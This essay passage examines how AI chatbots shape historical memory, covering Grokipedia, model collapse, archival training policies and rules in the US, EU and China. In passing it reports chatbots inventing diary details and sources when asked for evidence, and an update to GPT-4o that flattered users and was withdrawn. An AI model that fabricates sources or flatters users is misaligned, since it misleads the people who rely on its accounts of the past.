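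These figures don't measure how much of the AI text is wrong or how much is about history. They include pages where a historian used AI only to polish a few sentences. Visokay and colleagues also cite a study of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. There seems to be no comparable estimate for school textbooks.

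Publishing a correction online may not be enough to fix a model's answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims before and after its staff wrote about those claims.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Software was writing parts of Wikipedia long before language models could. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) examined 889 articles from Wikipedia's language editions and flagged 13.3% of them, including 41.5% of those in Swahili, as the work of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool. Translation can carry one language's account of an event into another, but leaving out the flagged articles barely changed the differences in framing between editions. The study doesn't measure how much text came from language models.

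Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. The language model Grok writes and revises the articles, and readers can only suggest corrections. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all of its 885,279 original entries with Wikipedia. Of these, 56% carried a notice that the text came from Wikipedia. Some of the others also contained text copied from Wikipedia, including an entry on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's typing error.

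Grok focused its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles and favoured biographies, politics, society and history. Grokipedia's sources were weaker than Wikipedia's. At least one website blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors was cited in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, updated October 2026) compared 1,000 newer pairs of articles. Grokipedia relied less on academic and journalistic sources, and more on user-generated content, think tanks and campaigning organizations. The researchers classified the types of sources but did not check the claims, so these results don't show that Grokipedia's articles are wrong.

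*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the people in an article and the relations between them were largely similar in the two encyclopedias, but Grokipedia used more moral language and emphasized conflict more. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier work that placed Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Such differences in framing resemble those that slightly moved readers' opinions in the experiment by Shu and colleagues.

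Competition may also have helped Wikipedia. In a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, described by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf found that articles with a Grokipedia counterpart then received more views and more human editing. But Karell and colleagues note that Wikipedia has reported a substantial drop in traffic and blamed generative AI. This drop may reduce the number of readers who become editors.

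### Models trained on the output of models

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of the loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In what the team calls "model collapse", unusual content disappears first, and later the output has little in common with the original text. When they kept 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

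Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and kept all the earlier data, adding each model's output to it. This prevented collapse in several kinds of model. In their simplest mathematical case, the error of the nth model is n times that of the first if new data replaces the old. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

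or about 1.64 times the first model's error. The web is closer to this second case, because old pages and old crawls remain available beside the new text. Total collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep using them.

But the original text still becomes a smaller part of the corpus. After ten rounds that each add as much text as there was at the start, it makes up one-eleventh. A low average error is also weak evidence that the error is low for any single village.

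A simple calculation shows why rare accounts are the first to go. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents about an event, and k of them include a certain detail. A model writes 1,000 new documents, each of which includes the detail with probability k/1,000, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that the detail vanishes in one round is

(1 − k/1,000)<sup>1,000</sup>

| Documents that include the detail | Chance it is gone after one round | Chance it is gone after ten rounds |
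|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost zero | almost zero |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | about 18% |
| 1 | 37% | about 84% |

In this example, the detail disappears by chance, without any censorship. Once it is missing from every document, later models can't learn it from the corpus. Real models may lose it sooner, because they tend to repeat the most common version of a story. If developers keep the original document in the corpus, the detail stays there, although a model may still rarely mention it.

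The diary Gemini invented for Sand shows how a common story can replace a rare one. Gemini described the schoolgirl Setsuko as moving from pride to "profound disillusionment" with the war. In the real entry, she hoped to become "no weaker" than the Japanese women who had died on Saipan. When Sand asked for sources, Gemini and ChatGPT invented more details. If someone posted Gemini's version online, the next training corpus could contain it while the real diary remained on paper. No published study seems to have traced a historical claim from one model's answer to a web page and then into a later model.

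### Documents, teachers, museums and families

A model's output can't alter paper records. Historians recovered the history of the Haitian Revolution from such records, and they could do the same for an event that chatbots had described poorly for decades. But someone would have to suspect a gap and go to the archive.

Teachers can train people to look for gaps in models' answers. At the University of Leeds, Waddington runs a nine-week seminar series in which students compare the answers with the scholarship and see how different wording changes what a model will discuss. Waddington doesn't report a measured effect, and most people who ask a chatbot about the past will never take such a course.

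Chatbots can keep people from reaching the expert knowledge that museums and memorials hold. Makhortykh points out that more good information about genocides is available than ever before, but chatbot users already have an answer and don't need to follow a link to a memorial's website. People also use AI to make fake historical material, which may lead others to distrust real photographs and documents. Makhortykh thinks chatbots could direct people to memorials instead, if developers designed them to.

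Families can contradict a chatbot about events that a grandparent lived through, but they become less able to do so as communicative memory, which people pass on in conversation, fades. Family stories have biases too. In *Opa war kein Nazi* (2002), Harald Welzer, Sabine Moller and Karoline Tschuggnall found that German grandchildren often retold their grandparents' stories so that the grandparents became opponents or victims of the Nazis. A chatbot might well be more accurate than the stories told in such a family.

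Comparing answers from more than one chatbot can also help. DeepSeek's correct answer about Setsuko's diary would have given anyone who asked all three chatbots a reason to doubt the other two. Agreement between chatbots is less informative, since they may share mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these protections work against the mistakes of a chatbot that many people consult every day.

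### Opening archives that few people could read

Models can also bring neglected accounts back into use. In two and a half years of working with generative AI, Waddington has built archival databases in days instead of months and found Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known about. In the Netherlands, the GLOBALISE project uses handwriting recognition to make millions of pages from the Dutch East India Company searchable. Until recently, only specialists who could read the old script and had months to spend could use such papers.

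This could partly reverse the loss of rare accounts, since a letter can enter a training corpus only once it has been transcribed. It might also help with the silences that Trouillot describes, but only where someone made a record and an archive kept it.

The same tools make mistakes that could enter the catalogues. When Waddington uploaded the record of a conference that Hitler held with his commanders in November 1939, one system identified the title and date, then returned a message that it could not process the document. Another described the figures on an antisemitic election poster as idealized "Aryans", although they were caricatures of Jewish politicians. Researchers who can see the poster will notice the mistake, but those who are blind or have only the catalogue entry will not. Archives can reduce this risk by publishing the scan beside the AI's transcription or description and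 marking which parts a person has checked.

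## Who should be responsible for historical fidelity

In most countries, no law makes anyone responsible for whether a chatbot's account of a famine matches the documented record. Six groups could take on all or part of this responsibility.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can change | Its interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training data, rating guidelines, prompts and every version | Almost everything about a model | Useful products, few scandals and access to national markets |
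| Governments | Whatever the law lets them demand | Laws, purchases, curricula and state archives | Well-informed citizens, but also a flattering national history |
| Archives and libraries | Their own records and where these came from | Who may copy, digitize or search the records | Use of the collections, and the trust of donors and communities |
| Historians and memorial institutions | The scholarship, including its real disagreements | The reference narratives and questions in a test | Accuracy, but also reputation and funding |
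| Independent auditors | Answers, but rarely their causes | Public pressure on developers | Continued access to models, and findings that people notice |
| Users | One answer at a time | Their questions and their choice of chatbot | A reliable answer, or sometimes a welcome one |

The people who can change a model are mostly not historians, and few historians can see how a company made it.

### What developers publish

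Developers publish more about how their models should behave than about the data they trained them on. In its Model Spec, a public description of the behaviour it wants, OpenAI asks models to describe significant views fairly and give more weight to those with better evidence. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks for balance where informed people disagree but rejects false balance where the evidence is clear. These rules are sensible for history, but they don't settle which questions about Jedwabne are still open. Someone has to decide that when rating answers, and companies mostly keep their rating guidelines private.

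Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI has published Grok's since May 2025. Most companies' model cards (technical descriptions that accompany a release) name only broad categories of training data, such as public web pages and licensed text.

Companies do not always announce new versions of their models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. If an update softened the model's account of a colonial war, the change would be subtler still, and OpenAI could announce it only if someone there had noticed it.

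Programmers get more warning than people who use a chat window. The big companies list retirement dates for the dated snapshots they offer through their APIs, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to keeping the parameters of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. That prevents versions from being permanently lost, but it doesn't entitle historians to query them.

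If developers alone were responsible for historical fidelity, they would be judging their own models. They also sell in countries whose governments disagree about the past, so a company could lose a market by restoring a sentence about a massacre. Even a company without such worries would have to choose which historians to consult, and its choice would affect the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive.

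The legal scholar Shur-Ofry (2025), in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, adds that people tend to trust whoever looks after the past because museums, libraries and archives have traditionally done so as a public service, but private companies may not put the public interest first. With Guy Pessach, Shur-Ofry proposes treating those who convey collective memory through AI as "memory fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law obliges to act in another person's interest. Memory fiduciaries would owe their users a duty of integrity, which means meeting standards of accuracy and trying to be consistent with historical facts.

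Judges could develop such a duty case by case, so no ministry would have to write a list of correct facts. But someone has to bring a case, and a person who reads a sanitized account doesn't know what is missing and has usually lost no money. Descendants of the victims have much more at stake, but a duty to users might not cover them if they had never used the chatbot. Shur-Ofry also hopes to apply the accuracy obligations in the EU's AI Act to collective memory. As written, they apply to "high-risk" systems such as hiring software, which would not normally include a chatbot that answers questions about history.

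### What governments require

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A public summary of a model's training content | Applies to new models since August 2025 and to older ones from August 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14319 | Federal agencies buy only models that meet two principles, one of which includes "historical accuracy" | In force since July 2025 |
| US budget office guidance, M-26-04 | Contract terms and disclosures that put the order into effect | Expires in December 2027 unless renewed |
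| US General Services Administration contract clause | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy | In effect since 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | "Core socialist values", and also accuracy | In force since August 2023 |
| European laws against genocide denial | Punishment for public denial of certain genocides | In force, but largely untested on chatbots |

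According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's summary of a model's training data describes public and private datasets and lists the large public ones, which should help rightsholders check how developers used their work. The official template also calls for a list of the web domains that supplied the most text, the top 10% for a large company. A historian could use this list to see whether a ministry's website was a major source. But most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found came from other sites, so the list would reveal little of it. The summary must explain how the developer removed illegal content, but apparently not how the developer used quality filters, which can remove far more.

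The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission will not audit the content itself but can act on complaints or on warnings from a panel of scientists, and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A provisional deal in May 2026 to amend the Act did not change this timetable, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

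Under the US order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models whose answers are truthful, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's first example of the problem is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, evidently a reference to Gemini's pictures. The order covers only federal purchases, but it could affect everyone's answers because a company might not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

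Russell Vought, the White House budget director, followed with guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to request four things from every supplier: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way for users to report bad answers. For some uses, agencies may also ask about system prompts, training steps that affect factual accuracy, bias tests, and features that make a model cite its sources. They may ask about any change made to comply with another government's rules, which could reveal Chinese censorship or an adjustment for a European law against Holocaust denial. The guidance includes no similar question about changes made to please officials in Washington, and it doesn't require agencies to publish what they learn. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their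 policies. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies the guidance to its own purchases.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, and three other groups objected that the June draft invoked "historical accuracy" without explaining how a developer should implement or measure it. The groups feared that developers would adjust models to suit whichever administration was in power, because the government could judge compliance with its own tests and end contracts over the results. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also raised concerns about the draft (Will, 2026).

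The GSA removed most of the disputed wording. The new text requires a contractor to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritizes accuracy (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). That passage no longer includes the word "historical," but the order and the budget office's guidance still do. The government can still test models for truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a formal rulemaking will follow.

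One part of the clause comes close to a rule against silent drift. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about any material change that materially increases bias or makes a model less truthful. But the contractor first has to notice the change and judge it material, and a company could easily decide that a missing fact about a massacre doesn't qualify. The public also doesn't receive the notice.

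China's Interim Measures apply to services for the general public. Providers must uphold core socialist values and must not generate prohibited content, such as content that undermines national unity. They must also take steps to make answers accurate and training data truthful, objective and diverse. When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report to the authorities. The procedure does not require the provider to tell users that an account of the past has changed.

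A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, which a national standard later built on, also limits how often a model can refuse to answer. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's history and its heroes and martyrs. Companies therefore have good reason to give the official version of history, since they can neither refuse a question about it nor risk an unwelcome answer. This may help explain why newer Chinese models refuse less and reframe more, though the standard is unlikely to be the only cause.

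Laws against genocide denial are harder to apply to chatbots. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish people who publicly deny or grossly trivialize certain genocides in a way likely to incite violence or hatred. In Germany, publicly denying the Holocaust is punishable by up to five years in prison. These laws were written for people who mean to tell the public something, whereas a chatbot has no legal intent and usually answers one user in private. Someone who posts a chatbot's denial online can be prosecuted, but a company's liability probably depends on what its staff knew and on whether the chatbot posts publicly, as Grok does on X. The Paris investigation that covers Grok's answer about Auschwitz may clarify this.

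Denial laws also miss most bad answers. Most of the non-factual answers to HistoricalMisinfo's neutral prompts were sanitized or falsely balanced, and a prosecutor can do little about an answer that merely leaves out who did the killing.

### The power to compel accuracy

A government that can require accurate answers about the past has to decide, or appoint someone to decide, which answers are accurate. It can use that power to impose an official history. China's measures require both accuracy and adherence to core socialist values, and a company whose model gives a sanitized account of Tiananmen can satisfy the regulator on both requirements.

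The American order has a milder form of the same problem. It describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to truth, and one of its examples is incorporating concepts such as systemic racism into a model. Historians have documented the laws and official practices that kept Black Americans out of schools, juries and whole neighbourhoods, and many call this systemic racism. Suppliers can't know what the government's tests will penalize, so one that wants to keep its contract might drop the term, or might shorten the account of the laws as well. The order doesn't call for that, and nobody has shown that it changed any model's account of segregation.

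The United States and China differ mainly in who can object. EPIC could publish its complaint, and the GSA then changed its draft. A Chinese organization that publicly attacked the censorship rules would take a serious risk. Courts, a free press and independent historians therefore matter more than the wording of a rule. Because these protections can weaken, a legislature should consider, before creating any power, how a less scrupulous successor might use it.

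Governments can also contradict each other. Cyprus made it a crime in 2015 to deny the Armenian genocide, while Turkey has prosecuted writers for calling the killings a genocide. A company that wanted to avoid trouble in both countries might give each a different account of 1915. In July 2025 an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts after officials complained that they insulted President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey.

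Governments can still require companies to disclose their data sources, announce changes and keep old models, without an official deciding what happened in 1915. The disclosures should be public, because a government that receives them privately can use them to pressure a company.

Some governments also support public language models. Shur-Ofry defends these models by arguing that collective memory is a public good, meaning that many people can share it without using it up and it is hard to exclude anyone from it. Companies have little reason to pay for the heritage of a small language community, so the market will probably neglect it. A public model could include that heritage, but the state could also shape what people remember by choosing the training text. Outsiders could check the state's choices if it published the data.

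### Archives and the trained model

Archives hold much of the record that models lack, and AI companies are increasingly asking them for it. *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026), written by the university's librarian, offers archives a policy for responding. Its core rule bars "irreversible models" from archival collections unless a developer can trace outputs to individual items, give the archive meaningful attribution and accept an enforceable right to stop further use.

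By default, an archive that follows the protocol would refuse to let companies train general-purpose models on its collections. It would allow retrieval systems, which leave the documents under its control and search them when a user asks a question. It could also allow small models trained on a single collection, provided it can shut them down. The protocol does not cover public domain material unless a donor agreement, community practice or ethical restriction applies.

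In *Memory Without Origin*, Lo (2026) imagines someone who knows that a community lost its land in 1887, and knows the terms that were agreed and broken, but can't name the document or archive that established this. Nobody could check or contest such knowledge. Lo argues that training a large model produces this situation because the content enters the parameters without a record of where it came from.

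The argument then depends on a distinction between access and stewardship. An archive should let a researcher read an oral history unless it can identify a specific harm, but it needs a positive justification before it does something permanent to a collection itself. Lo counts training a model as stewardship because no later archivist can withdraw the oral history from the finished model. The families who gave the interviews could not have foreseen this use, and they can't correct how the model represents them.

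Lo accepts that no current method can reliably trace a large model's answer to particular training documents. A developer can log which documents went in, and a retrieval system can cite what it found, but tracing an answer back through the parameters yields only probabilities. Lo therefore expects archives to refuse most requests to train models on their material, and thinks they should while this limit remains.

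For retrieval, the protocol requires every factual statement to have a citation with the collection, the item, the page or timestamp where available, the institution and a link. If the system can't provide these, it must withhold the statement or reply "Insufficient evidence in the retrieved archival sources to answer." Under this rule, ChatGPT's correct lead to Goebbels's diary would have come with a reference that the next user could check.

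In Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101*, Dave Hansen welcomes this citation standard but rejects the rule on training. Hansen argues that a condition no technology can meet is a ban. Archives have always restricted particular papers that could harm someone, but the protocol restricts whole collections because of the tool a user brings. We don't ask historians to trace every idea they absorbed, or demand the right to destroy a book if an archive later dislikes it.

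Hansen also expects the burden to fall on the wrong people, because a large company has lawyers to negotiate attribution, audits and payments and a small research group doesn't. To exclude commercial users, an archive would have to identify every user and find out what they intend to do. Documents that anyone can copy have no bargaining value, so an archive that hopes to sell training rights has a reason to keep them offline. Hansen prefers Wikipedia's approach, which keeps its content free and charges companies such as Amazon and Microsoft for a convenient feed.

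The protocol's effect on historical fidelity depends largely on the size of the collection. Training on one rare letter would hardly change a model's answers, and a retrieval system could still show the letter to a reader with its shelf mark, so keeping it out of training would do little harm. But if an archive held thousands of testimonies in a language with little text online, keeping them out could leave the model dependent on state media for that language. The archive would then have to weigh the wishes of the people who gave the testimonies against the worse account that everyone else would get.

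Lo has since softened the protocol's slogan, which was "No access without control" in the January version. Lo's April essay replaced "control" with "accountability". The University of Virginia Library's *Joining Forces* describes a related Statement of Shared Practice, a voluntary commitment for twelve months from 3 April 2026. Signatories can see an anonymized list of the training requests others have received, which should help them negotiate with companies that already know what terms each archive accepted. The statement had eleven founding signatories, according to WashU Libraries' *Statement of Shared Practice on AI Training Models and Archival Collections*.

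The protocol is much less useful once records are public. In *Provenance Without Context*, metaarchivist makes this point about the Nazi Party's membership files, which the US National Archives released online a few weeks after the protocol appeared. Anyone could then apply AI to them, as the newspaper Die Zeit did.

Archives could also explain their collections better. The "datasheets" AI researchers use to document datasets drew on archival theory. Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarizes an article in which Frances Corry suggests that archives could now borrow from AI documentation and tell users how a collection came about as well as what it contains. A retrieval system could pass this information on. Someone who asked about Colonel Sans Souci would then learn that the French command had compiled the papers, which partly explains why he barely appears in them.

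Copyright limits what archives can put online. Shur-Ofry supports exceptions that let museums and archives digitize whole collections, as some countries have recently introduced. The American doctrine of fair use favours partial or altered copies, but Shur-Ofry thinks readers need complete originals for extreme events such as the Holocaust, because a summary makes it harder to grasp that they really happened. Shur-Ofry's proposal conflicts with Lo's, because a crawler can copy a complete original as soon as it is online.

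### Historians, auditors and users

Historians know what a good answer should contain, and Holocaust memorials have long experience in recognizing denial. But both groups can change a model's answers only by persuading its developer or by publishing more themselves. Some memorial institutions belong to a state. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, for example, researches and prosecutes crimes against the Polish nation, and parliament elects its president. Independent historians can also overlook the same event, as they did with the Haitian Revolution. Universities reward books and articles, so few historians will want to check the same 200 answers every time a company updates its chatbot.

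Independent auditors can do this repetitive work and publish the results without anyone's permission, but developers can cut off their access or prohibit automated questions. Auditors also choose the events, the expected answers and the AI judge, and each choice can bias the audit. For example, a developer that trained its model to match the mistaken answer key on Cambodia would have made the model less accurate.

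Users have the most direct interest in a good answer, and together they see far more answers than any auditor. But each user sees only a few, and most would not notice an omission. Developers can learn from complaints, but a nationalist group could organize thousands of them against an accurate account. If a developer treated complaints as votes, the largest or angriest group would decide what the model says about the past.

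Shur-Ofry thinks competition policy affects collective memory because users who have several chatbots to choose from can compare them. When Shur-Ofry and colleagues asked models about prominent historical figures, the models tended to name the same few people, such as Lincoln and Darwin. Combining several models added others, including Florence Nightingale and Marie Curie. Competition therefore seems to increase variety, but it is less likely to restore a fact that every developer's filters removed.

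### What each measure would expose

| Measure | Failure it would expose | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshots for researchers | Drift that nobody suspected at the time | Changes in system prompts or search results, unless someone saved those too | Running old models |
| Change notes on historical topics | Changes that the developer found | Events it didn't test | Testing before each release |
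| Public test panels | Sanitization, false balance and drift in the chosen events | Other events, and models trained for the test | Historians' time |
| Citation of sources | Invented evidence and reliance on partisan sources | Facts that the answer leaves out | Retrieval, and longer answers |
| Plural reference narratives | One-sided accounts, and bias in the test itself | Omissions that all the narratives share | Negotiation between institutions |
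| A right to contest an answer | Specific errors that someone recognizes | Anything that no affected person sees | Review of complaints, including organized ones |

Snapshots are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs about $500 a year to store at typical cloud prices. Running it might take 32 specialized chips at $2.50 an hour each, or about $13,400 for a week. A company that opened fifty old versions to researchers for one week a year would pay roughly $670,000 a year to run them, which a leading developer could afford far more easily than a history department.

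Old versions may lack newer safeguards, and a rival or a criminal could misuse stolen parameters. Companies could reduce these risks by keeping the models on their own computers and letting approved researchers query them. But researchers could lose access if a company closed. Many countries require publishers to deposit a copy of each book with a national library, and a similar law could require companies to deposit an encrypted copy of each widely used model.

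Change notes would cost less but depend on the developer's honesty and attention. A useful note would name the events whose accounts changed and show the old and new answers side by side. The GSA's seven-day notice could be a starting point if companies had to publish it and report every substantial change, including those they consider improvements, because other people may see them as omissions.

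Staff time for a test panel costs more than computing. In the earlier example of 200 events, generating the 30,000 answers would cost $180, at 400 tokens each and $15 per million tokens. If five institutions each spent half a day per event writing a reference narrative, the writing would take 500 working days, or more than two years for one historian. Covering more languages would add to the work.

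The institutions would then have to combine their narratives. They might treat a fact as core if it appears in all five and as disputed if it appears in only some. A good answer would state the core facts plainly and attribute the disputed ones. But requiring all five gives every institution a veto, so a state-run institute could keep the perpetrators off the core list by not mentioning them. If four narratives were enough, another institution would have to omit them too. The panel could also require institutions to support their omissions with evidence, which would be harder for a denier than simply leaving something out.

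Plural narratives have a precedent in schools. Israeli and Palestinian teachers wrote a history textbook that prints their two accounts side by side, with blank space between them for pupils' notes. In 2010 Israel's education ministry stopped a school from using it. Shur-Ofry's principle of "multiplicity" is less demanding. AI companies would only have to alert users that other accounts exist and encourage them to look further. That suits the dispute over the radio, but on the Holocaust it could produce false balance unless the company distinguished disagreement from denial.

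People in the EU already have a limited right to contest answers, because data protection law lets them demand the correction of false personal data about themselves. The law protects only the living, so people killed in a massacre have no claim, and their grandchildren can't bring one for them. A broader right could let anyone submit a document that contradicts an answer and receive a reasoned reply. Asking for evidence would discourage some organized campaigns, and publishing the replies would let historians see how a company decides. The company should not have to change an answer just because someone took offence.

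### Whether anyone should certify history

All these measures face the objection that no institution should certify history. A strong example is the monument at Jedwabne, which until 2001 blamed the Gestapo and Nazi gendarmerie for the massacre there. If a panel of respected institutions had drawn up a test in 1995, it might well have listed that claim as a core fact and marked down a model for correctly naming the Polish neighbours.

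This is a good argument against issuing certificates, but a weaker one against publishing tests. A panel could date each reference narrative, list its sources, print dissenting opinions and keep the old versions. It could report that in March a model stopped naming the perpetrators, without grading the model pass or fail. When a book like Gross's appeared, the panel would revise its narrative in public. Companies would probably still advertise their scores and train models to match the narratives, so a panel might become an authority without wanting to. Several panels in different countries would reduce that risk but cost more.

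It is probably safest if the people who can change a model are not the ones who judge what it says about the past. Developers would keep old versions and announce changes, because nobody else can. Legislatures would require this but leave the content of answers to historians, except where existing law forbids denial of historical events. Historians would write the reference narratives, auditors would run the tests, and archives would supply documents for models to retrieve and perhaps store the deposited models. A levy on AI companies could pay for the work, if the companies had no say in who received the money.

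This arrangement needs a government willing to let others criticize its history. Where a government is unwilling, outsiders can still do part of the work. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' parameters, so a university abroad can keep every version without asking the company or the state. Some of the most strictly censored models are therefore easier to preserve than the leading American ones, whose parameters only their developers hold.
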